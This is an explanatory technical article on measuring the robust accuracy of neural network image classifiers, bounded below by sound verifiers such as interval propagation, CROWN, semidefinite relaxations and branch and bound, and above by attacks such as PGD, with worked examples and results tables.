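# Robust accuracy between a verified lower bound and an attack upper bound

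## Robust accuracy and the two numbers that bound it

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy in which every pixel has changed too little for a person to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right no matter which allowed change an adversary makes. Measuring ordinary accuracy takes one run of the network per test input, but robust accuracy depends on a vast number of altered versions of each input, so nobody can compute it exactly for most neural networks. Researchers instead compute a lower bound with a verifier, which is a program that proves statements about a network, and an upper bound with attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples.

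### Definitions

A classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k from an input x and predicts the class with the highest score. Each test input has a true class y.

The perturbation set B(x) contains all changed versions of x that count as allowed. Papers usually take the inputs within a distance ε, the radius, in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm an adversary may change every pixel at once, but none of them by more than ε:

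B(x) = { valid x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j }

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an array with a pixel at 1.03 is not a valid image. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) therefore considers only the valid inputs in the ball.

The margin is the lead of the true class over its closest rival:

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′)

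An input is robust if its margin stays positive over the whole perturbation set. True robust accuracy is the share of the n test inputs for which this holds:

x is robust ⇔ min over x′ in B(x) of m(x′) > 0

true robust accuracy = (number of robust test inputs) / n

The perturbation set of x includes x itself, so an input that the network already misclassifies cannot be robust. True robust accuracy therefore never exceeds ordinary accuracy.

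Papers treat ties differently. The rule above counts every tie against the network, whereas Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a tie to the class with the smallest index. This choice affects only inputs whose smallest margin is exactly zero. The choice of reference label matters more. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, and Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define local robustness by comparing the network's prediction on x′ with its prediction on x, without using the true class. A network that classifies an image of a cat as a dog under every perturbation is therefore locally robust at that image, but the image adds nothing to its robust accuracy.

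### Why the exact value is out of reach

The exact robust accuracy of a linear classifier is easy to compute. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation against a class k moves every pixel by ε in the direction that reduces the true class's margin over k. If we ignore the limits on valid pixel values, the margin shrinks by exactly ε · ‖w_y − w_k‖₁, where w_y and w_k are the weight vectors of the true class y and class k, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) start from this case in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, then show why it doesn't extend to neural networks. A network's gradient changes from point to point, so the gradient at x is a poor guide to the margin elsewhere in the ball.

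Most of the verification literature deals with ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, z), so each is either on (passing z along) or off (giving zero). Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear, and finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But there can be too many on/off patterns to solve a linear program for each. Some units stay on or stay off over the whole perturbation set, but if 50 others can switch, a single input has up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵.

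Complexity theory gives little hope of a fast verification method that always works. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They turned a logical formula made of three-part clauses into a network whose inputs stand for truth values. For each clause, a small group of units computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where the q's are the truth values of the three parts. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The outputs of n clauses can add up to n only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so a fast way to decide whether the network can reach n would also solve a problem for which no fast method is known.

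The original NP-hardness proof had gaps. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) noticed that the units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. They repaired the construction and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output.

Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists, given an input, a radius and a ReLU classifier, is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. Papers commonly shorten the pair to "robustness verification is NP-complete". *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to approximate the smallest ℓ₁ change that fools a network of n neurons, even within a factor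 of about ln n.

These are worst-case results. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they construct the networks their proof needs without considering how likely training is to produce them. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no verifier can settle every case in polynomial expected time even after random noise is added to every weight. Particular networks can still be tractable. Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for one classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) at ε = 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved the rest robust, so true robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. For larger networks, or networks trained without regard to verification, some inputs usually remain unsettled when the time limit expires.

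### Three verdicts, and the inequality

An evaluation can reach three verdicts on an input that the network classifies correctly.

- **Proved robust.** A sound verifier, one that never calls a non-robust input robust, has shown that the margin stays positive on all of B(x). It may do so, for instance, by computing an interval that must contain each score and checking that the interval of the true class lies wholly above the others, the test in Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*.
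- **Broken.** An attack has found an x′ in B(x) that the network misclassifies. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on x′ and measuring its distance from x.
- **Undecided.** The verifier has no proof and the attacks have no counterexample.

Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness, that when a proof fails, either the input is not robust or the verification method is too loose to certify it. A failed attack is also inconclusive, because a better attack might succeed. Tjeng and colleagues note that even a complete verifier, which would settle every input given unlimited time, leaves some undecided under a time limit.

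Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Attack accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly both unperturbed and after every attack tried. To see how they relate to the true value, give each test input i three marks, each either 0 or 1:

- cᵢ = 1 if the input is classified correctly and proved robust
- rᵢ = 1 if the input is robust
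- aᵢ = 1 if the input is classified correctly and no attack has broken it

If cᵢ = 1 then rᵢ = 1, because the verifier is sound. If rᵢ = 1 then aᵢ = 1, because a robust input is classified correctly to begin with and has no adversarial example for an attack to find. So cᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every input, and averaging over the test set gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

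The difference aᵢ − cᵢ equals 1 exactly when the input is undecided, meaning that the network classifies it correctly, no attack has succeeded on it and no verifier has proved it robust. The gap between the two accuracies is the average of these differences over the test set, so it equals the share of undecided inputs. This holds however the network was trained, and the only requirement on the attack side is that every reported x′ lies in B(x) and changes the prediction.

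*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) writes the same interval with strict inequality signs, but all three numbers are equal when every input is settled, as for the digit classifier above. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) allows for equality, since its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, is never below its certified accuracy.

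### A worked example

For example, a network might misclassify 120 of 1,000 unperturbed test inputs. Attacks succeed on another 230, a verifier proves 560 robust, and 90 remain undecided.

| Group | Inputs | Count toward certified accuracy | Count toward attack accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misclassified unperturbed | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken by an attack | 230 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 90 | 0 | 90 |
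| Proved robust | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 650 |

Ordinary accuracy is 88%, certified accuracy is 56% and attack accuracy is 65%. True robust accuracy is at least 56% and at most 65%, and the gap of 9 percentage points comes from the 90 undecided inputs. Any number of them, from none to all 90, could be robust, and we have no reason from these counts to favour the middle of the interval.

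Further attacks and verification can only narrow the interval. If a stronger attack breaks 30 of the 90 undecided inputs, the upper bound falls to 62% and the lower bound does not change. If a longer verifier run then proves 40 of the remaining 60 robust, the lower bound rises to 60%, with 20 inputs still undecided. The true robust accuracy stays the same throughout because the network has not changed.

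The attacks broke 230 of the 880 inputs that the network had classified correctly, a success rate of 26.1%. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives 73.9%, but this is not the attack accuracy because it leaves out the 120 misclassified inputs. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) defines adversarial examples only for correctly classified inputs, so an attack success rate based on that definition excludes misclassified inputs unless someone adds them back.

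### When papers report error

Many papers, especially early ones, report error instead of accuracy. Error is 100% minus accuracy, so the bounds swap. Attack error becomes the lower bound on the true robust error, and the share of inputs without a proof becomes the upper bound. In the worked example, the true robust error lies between 35% (from the attack) and 44% (from the verifier).

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use the term "robust error" for the fraction of examples without a certificate. The name suggests the true error, but the quantity is an upper bound on it. They print it beside the error under PGD (projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps and returns to the ball after each one). Two of their MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 look like this after conversion:

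| Network | Error under PGD | Share without a certificate | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained with the verifier's bound | 4.11% | 5.82% | 94.18% | 95.89% |
| Ordinary training | 81.68% | 100% | 0% | 18.32% |

The attack gives the smaller number in the error columns and the larger one in the accuracy columns, because it proves failures while the verifier proves successes. Remembering what each tool proves is safer than remembering only that "the verifier gives the lower bound", which is true of the accuracy columns but backwards for the error columns.

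The labels can also mislead, because "empirical robust accuracy" can mean either bound. Mangal and colleagues use it for the upper bound, the share that survives the best available attack, while Maleki and colleagues use it for the lower bound, the share their verifier certifies.

### What the interval holds for

The inequality compares results on the same input, so both numbers must refer to the same network, perturbation set and inputs. If a verifier runs on 200 test images and the attacks run on 10,000, robust accuracy may not lie between the two percentages, since the 200 may be easier than the rest. Two training runs of one architecture produce different networks, so a bound for one may not hold for the other.

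Certified accuracy and attack accuracy measured at different radii still bound true robust accuracy if the certified radius is the larger one, because enlarging the perturbation set cannot raise true robust accuracy. For example, a certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 and an attack accuracy at ε = 0.05 enclose the true value at either radius, though more loosely than they might if the radii matched. If the radii are swapped, the two figures are no longer guaranteed to enclose the true value, and the certified accuracy at 0.05 can exceed the attack accuracy at 0.1 even if both are correct.

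The interval also applies only to the inputs tested. Zhang and Sun define expected robustness over the whole input distribution, so a claim about it has to allow for sampling error as well as the gap between the two bounds.

### Where the convention came from

Until 2017, papers proposing a defence typically reported the network's performance against the attacks known at the time. Raghunathan and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, in which defences such as defensive distillation looked successful until someone published a stronger attack. Exact methods existed but were slow. Carlini and colleagues had used one to analyse 10 inputs on a network of 72 nodes.

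The first certified defences, by Wong and Kolter and, independently, by Raghunathan and colleagues, provided a bound that holds against every attack in the perturbation set and takes reasonable time to compute. Such a bound may be far from the true value, so they needed something to compare it with. Raghunathan and colleagues write that they would ideally have used the true adversarial loss, but it was too difficult to compute. They instead used the error under PGD, which can be lower than the true error but never higher.

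They compared two networks of the same architecture on MNIST at ε = 0.1, one trained with their own bound, based on semidefinite programming (SDP), and the other with the linear-programming (LP) bound of Wong and Kolter. PGD produced 15% error on the SDP-trained network and 22% on the LP-trained one. The certificates favored the LP-trained network, since the LP verifier capped its error at 26%, while the SDP verifier could only cap the SDP-trained network's error at 35%. Robust accuracy is therefore between 65% and 85% for the SDP-trained network and between 74% and 78% for the LP-trained one. Because these intervals overlap, the evidence does not settle which network is more robust, although either bound alone would have suggested an answer.

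Raghunathan and colleagues also tested each network with the other's verifier. The LP method could only cap the SDP-trained network's error at 99%, a certified accuracy of 1%. The SDP method proves 65% of the same test images robust, so a reader who saw only the LP figure would greatly underestimate the network's robustness. Even without the SDP result, the attack error of 15% hints that the LP verifier may be at fault, but it cannot confirm this, because a weak attack would leave the same wide gap.

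## Computing the lower bound with a sound verifier

To compute certified accuracy, a verifier works through the test set one input at a time. Finding the smallest margin over the perturbation set is usually too hard, so the verifier computes a number L that the margin cannot fall below:

L ≤ min over x′ in B(x) of m(x′)

If L is positive, the smallest margin is positive too, and the input counts toward certified accuracy. If L is negative, the smallest margin could still be positive or negative. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) calls this outcome "unknown". The input stays undecided unless an attack succeeds or a tighter bound proves it robust.

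The verifier bounds the true class's lead over each rival class separately, and it proves an image robust only if every lower bound is positive. In an example from Maleki and colleagues, a deliberately loosened verifier was run on a handwritten 8. It proved the lead over eight of the nine rival digits, but its lower bound on the lead over the digit 2 was −0.04, so the image remained undecided. The full version of the same verifier raised that bound to 0.18 and proved the image robust.

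Verifiers differ in how close L comes to the true minimum and in how long they take. A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference. Its input is a single number x between −1 and 1, and its margin is

m(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For any x, one of the two units outputs 0 and the other outputs |x|, so the margin is 1.5 − |x|. Its smallest value is 0.5, at x = −1 and x = 1, so the network is robust over the whole range.

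### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer, starting from the limits on the pixels. For the lower limit of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower limit of the incoming value and each negative weight by the upper limit. For the upper limit it does the reverse. A ReLU unit turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

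In the toy network, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, but a negative lower bound does not prove robustness. A margin of −0.5 is impossible because both units would have to output 1, which requires x to be both 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately, so it cannot rule this combination out.

Interval bound propagation takes very little computation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) puts it at two forward passes through the network, and *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) puts it at four network evaluations to bound every layer. The 2018 paper also warns that the bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks. Loose bounds on one layer widen the bounds on the next, so the method proves little about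 a deep network unless training kept the intervals narrow.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method also uses the way each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose a verifier already has limits l and u for the value z that enters a ReLU unit. If l ≥ 0, the unit simply outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, meaning that the limits allow it to switch on or off within the perturbation set. The verifier then replaces the unit's bent graph with the triangle that encloses it:

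ReLU(z) ≥ 0

ReLU(z) ≥ z

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

These constraints are linear, so finding the smallest margin they allow is a linear program. Everything the network can compute satisfies them, so this margin cannot exceed the network's true minimum.

In the toy network, both units have l = −1 and u = 1, so the third line of the triangle gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when we add these bounds, so the outputs sum to at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which equals the true minimum and proves robustness.

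Linear-programming solvers are slow on large networks. CROWN avoids them by working backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where an unstable unit has a negative weight, CROWN replaces it with the upper line of the triangle. Where the weight is positive, it uses a lower line αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and repeating the substitution gives a linear function of the pixels, a·x′ + c. Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x, its smallest value is a·x + c − ε‖a‖₁, by the same reasoning as for a linear classifier.

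Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so an extension called α-CROWN can search for the best slopes by gradient ascent without losing soundness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, note that CROWN runs well on graphics processors and can be orders of magnitude faster than a linear-programming verifier. CROWN still needs far more computation than interval bounds. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, computing every layer's limits with linear bounds takes a number of network evaluations proportional to the number of inputs. A small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 inputs.

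Better optimisation cannot remove the slack in the triangle relaxation. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly on MNIST and CIFAR networks. They found that the exact solutions did not significantly narrow the gap between existing relaxed verifiers and PGD, and suggest that the whole family of methods faces an inherent barrier.

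Two units can each stay inside their own triangle while together taking values that no input produces. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build networks that exploit this in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. In one design, two units receive the same signal s with different offsets b > c, and the score of the true class depends on ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c). This difference is never negative, but if s runs from −1 to 1, with b = 0.5 and c = −0.5, separate triangles allow it to fall to −0.125.

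Verifiers can overcome the barrier in several ways. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) adds tighter inequalities for single units, and its fast algorithm beat the best result possible with triangle relaxations alone. Other verifiers constrain groups of units jointly or split the problem into cases.

### Semidefinite relaxation

In a second 2018 paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang constrain all units together. They rewrite z = ReLU(s) as three conditions: z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. The last condition forces z to equal either 0 or s, and the other two ensure that it equals the larger.

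The verifier then replaces every product of two variables, such as z² or zs, with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. In the real network, the entries of this matrix are the pairwise products of a single list of numbers. Enforcing this exactly would be as hard as solving the original problem, so the relaxation only requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This weaker condition still links the values of different units.

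A two-input example from the same paper shows the benefit of the semidefinite relaxation. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, with z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The sum z₁ + z₂ is at most 2, so a margin of 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ is at least 0.5. With interval bounds, each unit can reach 2, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin. With the triangle relaxation, the sum can reach 3, and the bound is −0.5. The semidefinite relaxation limits the sum to 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and gives a bound of about 0.09, which proves robustness because it is positive.

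The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the linear one can grow with the size of the network. For one hidden layer of m units with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear relaxation's bound on the summed outputs grows like md, while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than m√d + d√m. For a single ReLU unit, however, the linear (triangle) relaxation is tighter.

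On small fully connected MNIST networks, semidefinite relaxations took about 25 minutes per image on a 4-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the linear program. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the running time of these relaxations grows roughly with the cube of the network's size, which makes them impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

### Lipschitz bounds

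A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the true class's lead over class k changes by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance, then everywhere within distance ρ of x

f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) ≥ f_y(x) − f_k(x) − Kρ

A ReLU layer never increases the distance between two points, so multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a valid constant:

K = ‖w_y − w_k‖₂ · ‖W⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾‖₂ ⋯ ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂

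Here N is the number of layers, w_y and w_k are the last layer's weights for the two classes, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. K does not depend on the image, so once it has been computed for each pair of classes, checking a new image takes one run of the network and a few subtractions.

In the one-input toy network, the hidden weights (1, −1) and the output weights (−1, −1) both have norm √2. This gives K = √2 · √2 = 2 and a bound of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, as weak as the interval bound. The margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, which would give a bound of 0.5. K is too large because multiplying the norms assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the worst direction for the next layer.

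Under the ℓ2 norm, even this crude bound can beat more elaborate methods. Chiu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and an attack accuracy of 72.5%:

| Verifier | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s per image |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 5.0% | 289 s per image |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% | 1.2 s in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s per image |

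Methods such as α-CROWN compute linear bounds over a box, so they first enclose the ℓ2 ball in one. With n inputs, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. SDP-CROWN uses a semidefinite argument to compute linear bounds for the ball itself, which adds one parameter per layer. The comparison by Chiu and colleagues favours Lipschitz bounds, because they retrained all their networks to have small Lipschitz constants.

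The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 around a 784-pixel image has radius 2.8, so a bound based on an ℓ2 constant must hold over a region much larger than the ℓ∞ perturbation set.

### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem. Branch and bound picks an unstable ReLU unit and creates two subproblems, one in which the unit's input is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0. The unit is linear in each, so the verifier no longer needs a triangle relaxation for it. The verifier bounds the margin in both subproblems, sets aside any with a positive bound and splits the rest on another unit. The input is robust if every subproblem left unsplit has a positive bound.

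Even interval bounds can verify the one-input toy problem once it is split on the sign of x. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds when x is negative.

With triangles, the verifier needs two splits for the two-input example. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then z₁ = 0 and the triangle for z₂ gives a bound of 0.5, which verifies that half. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the bound stays at −0.5, so the verifier splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and obtains 0.5 in both parts. The proof for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 covers two of the four on/off patterns at once. Covering several patterns with one proof can save the verifier from examining all 2⁵⁰ patterns when 50 units are unstable.

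| Method | Bound on 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | Bound on 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intervals | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Product of layer norms | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| Triangles | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Triangles with branch and bound | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Much recent progress has come from bounding subproblems faster and needing fewer of them. Plain CROWN cannot make full use of the condition that a split adds. β-CROWN, from Wang and colleagues, builds that condition into the linear bound with an adjustable multiplier. Any non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing it at any time. BICCOS, from Zhou and colleagues, reuses results from subproblems already verified. For example, if the verifier has proved the case in which two particular units are both off, it can exclude that combination from the rest of the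 search.

The choice of verifier can change certified accuracy enormously. These results are for one convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, which came from adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs found by an attack) and has an attack accuracy of 76.5%:

| Verifier | Certified accuracy | Average time per image | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s | Wang and colleagues |
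| SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier | 43.4% | over 20 hours | Wang and colleagues |
| PRIMA, with linear constraints on groups of units | 44.5% | 136 s | Wang and colleagues |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 70.5% | 21 s | Wang and colleagues |
| BICCOS | 75.5% | 13 s | Zhou and colleagues |

The times come from different hardware, so only the large differences are meaningful. With CROWN alone, the network appears to have almost no provable robustness. With BICCOS, the bounds place its true robust accuracy between 75.5% and 76.5%.

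### Complete verifiers and time limits

Branch and bound is complete given enough time. Once it has split every unstable unit, no relaxation remains, so it either proves robustness on every piece or finds a counterexample. But each further split can double the number of pieces, so evaluators set a time limit.

When time runs out, the smallest bound among the remaining pieces is still a valid lower bound on the margin. If it is negative, the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the input is undecided, as it would be after a failed run of an incomplete verifier. Wang and colleagues deliberately stop their complete verifier early and use it as an incomplete one.

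Knowing that a verifier is complete is therefore not enough to predict how many inputs a run will settle. Wang and colleagues compared complete verifiers on 100 robustness problems for a CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit. An older branch-and-bound verifier based on linear programming timed out on 36% of them, and β-CROWN with a better rule for choosing splits timed out on 3%.

In the annual competition for these tools, a timeout, a crash and an "unknown" all score 0, while a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem has its own time limit, and the limits in one benchmark may add up to no more than six hours, for example 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear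 bounds, branch and bound and cutting planes. Anyone who reports a certified accuracy from such a tool should state the time limit and the hardware, since the tool may verify more inputs with a longer limit or a faster machine.

### Networks trained for a different relaxation

A verifier can also do badly because training prepared the network for another one. Raghunathan and colleagues ran three verifiers on three MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, using the same 1,000 test images. One is the SDP-trained network from their first paper, whose bound limits the gradient of the network's output. Another came from training with the linear-programming (LP) bound of Wong and Kolter, and the third from adversarial training. Converted from error to accuracy, the results are:

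| Training | LP verifier | Gradient verifier | New semidefinite verifier | Attack accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| With the gradient bound | 3% | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| With the LP bound | 78% | 7% | 80% | 82% |
| Adversarial | 0% | not applicable | 82% | 91% |

The LP and gradient verifiers again fail almost completely on each other's networks. Training with a verifier's bound favors weights for which that bound is tight. The LP bound is tight when units do not switch on or off within the perturbation set. The LP verifier approximates each unit that does switch with a triangle, which adds slack. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden units switch in the LP-trained network, compared with 75% in the gradient-trained one. The gradient verifier bounds the gradient over the whole input space, so it underestimates the robustness of a network whose gradients are small only near realistic images.

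The new semidefinite verifier certified the most images on each of the three networks, although none was trained for it. It raised the lower bound for the gradient-trained network from 65% to 80% without changing the network.

### Combining verifiers

An input counts toward certified accuracy if any sound verifier proves it robust for the given network and perturbation set, even if other verifiers fail to do so. The combined certified accuracy is therefore at least that of the best single verifier and at most the sum of the verifiers' individual certified accuracies. Verifiers can also be combined on a single input, with one proving that the correct class outscores some of the other classes and another proving it for the rest. Tools whose bounds hold only with some probability do not give this kind of lower bound. One example is the sampling method that Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025)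 present in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*.

If every verifier gets its full time, the order in which they run changes the cost but not the result. Maleki and colleagues recommend going from cheap to costly and stopping as soon as one verifier succeeds. If two verifiers cost about the same, the tighter one should go first, and if their costs are unclear, a trial on a few inputs can settle the order. For ℓ∞ perturbations, a sensible sequence is:

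1. Remove the inputs that the network misclassifies or an attack breaks, since no sound verifier can prove them (though running the verifier on some broken inputs is a useful check for errors).
2. Try interval propagation.
3. Try CROWN, then α-CROWN.
4. Run branch and bound up to a time limit.
5. Try a semidefinite verifier on what remains, if the network is small enough.

Running a fast verifier first, and a slow one only on the inputs the fast one fails to prove, takes an average of T₁ + (1 − p)T₂ per input, where T₁ and T₂ are the fast and slow verifiers' times per input and p is the share of inputs the fast one proves. If the fast verifier takes 1 second and proves 60% of inputs, and the slow one takes 100 seconds, the average falls from 100 seconds to 41. If the fast verifier proves nothing, it only adds its own running time.

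### The Cascading Robustness Verification experiment

Maleki and colleagues tested this approach in February 2026 on the gradient-trained MNIST network, running an LP verifier first and the semidefinite (SDP) verifier on whatever it left unproved. The attack accuracy below is 100% minus the success rate of PGD:

| ε | LP alone | SDP alone | Combined | Attack accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
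| 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |

At ε = 0.25, the combination raised certified accuracy from 22% to 36%. The paper's introduction gives the attack bound at this radius as 48%, but the PGD success rate of 58% in its appendix implies 42%. Either way, the combination narrowed the gap between the two bounds by 14 percentage points.

The average time per image fell from 156 minutes to 72, but running the LP verifier first accounts for only a small part of this. Running it before the full SDP verifier took 134 minutes, which is 86% of 156, as the running-time formula predicts when the LP verifier proves 14% of the images robust in negligible time. The 72-minute version also drops SDP constraints that barely affect the bound. Dropping them cut the SDP verifier's time to 84 minutes even without the LP verifier. Another version, which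 tried looser forms of the SDP before the full one, took 177 minutes, longer than the SDP verifier alone. At this radius, the loosest form used about 18 minutes per image and proved no images robust.

Maleki and colleagues expected the SDP relaxation, which is tighter and takes more compute, to prove whatever the LP could, but it did not. They give two reasons. The SDP solver often fails to converge on some inputs, which leaves no usable bound, and the network was trained with a different bound from either verifier's. The LP's triangle relaxation is tighter for a single unit, so the LP may also have a real advantage on some images.

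The overlap between the two verifiers suggests that the solver, rather than looseness, is the main problem. At ε = 0.10 and 0.15, adding the LP results did not raise the total, so the SDP verifier proved every image that the LP verifier proved. At ε = 0.25, the combined 36% is the sum of 14% and 22%, so the two had no image in common. If looseness were the main problem, the images that the LP verifier can prove should also be among the easier ones for the SDP verifier.

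On the LP-trained network at the same radius, the LP verifier proved 78% of the images robust and PGD broke the other 22%, so the bounds are equal and the SDP verifier could not tighten them. The paper reports a score of 22% for the SDP verifier on this network. But its SDP results for the two networks are identical at every radius, including running times to the hundredth of a minute, which suggests that the tables list one network's results twice. The 22% is therefore weak evidence of how the SDP verifier performs on the LP-trained network.

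## Computing the upper bound with attacks

A verifier has to account for every point in the perturbation set, but an attack only has to find one that the network misclassifies. The search typically runs the network on a few hundred or a few thousand points, which takes little enough compute to be practical for large networks.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD, the most popular attack, repeatedly changes the image so as to increase a loss, a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. Under the ℓ∞ norm it works like this:

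1. Start at x or at a random point in B(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a step size η, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into B(x) by clipping each pixel to its allowed range. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel that was 0.98 in the original image must stay between 0.949 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, such as 100. If the network still classifies the image correctly, restart from another random point.

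Writing P for the projection and L for the loss, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives a poor upper bound because it takes only one step, of size ε, and a network can learn to resist that step without resisting other attacks. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe how training on FGSM examples can suddenly reduce accuracy under PGD to about 0% while the network still withstands FGSM. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255 classifies 84.89% of unperturbed images correctly but none under AutoAttack.

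The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_k is the probability that the network assigns to class k. Its gradient is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇f_y + Σ over k ≠ y of p_k ∇f_k

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, every other p_k is close to 0, and the gradient is close to 0. If the true class's score is 110 higher than each other score, the other classes' probabilities are about 10⁻⁴⁸. Single-precision arithmetic rounds these to 0, so the gradient is 0 and PGD cannot change the input. Multiplying all scores by 100 turns a gap of 1.1 into a gap of 110 without changing any prediction, so a network can appear robust just because its scores are large.

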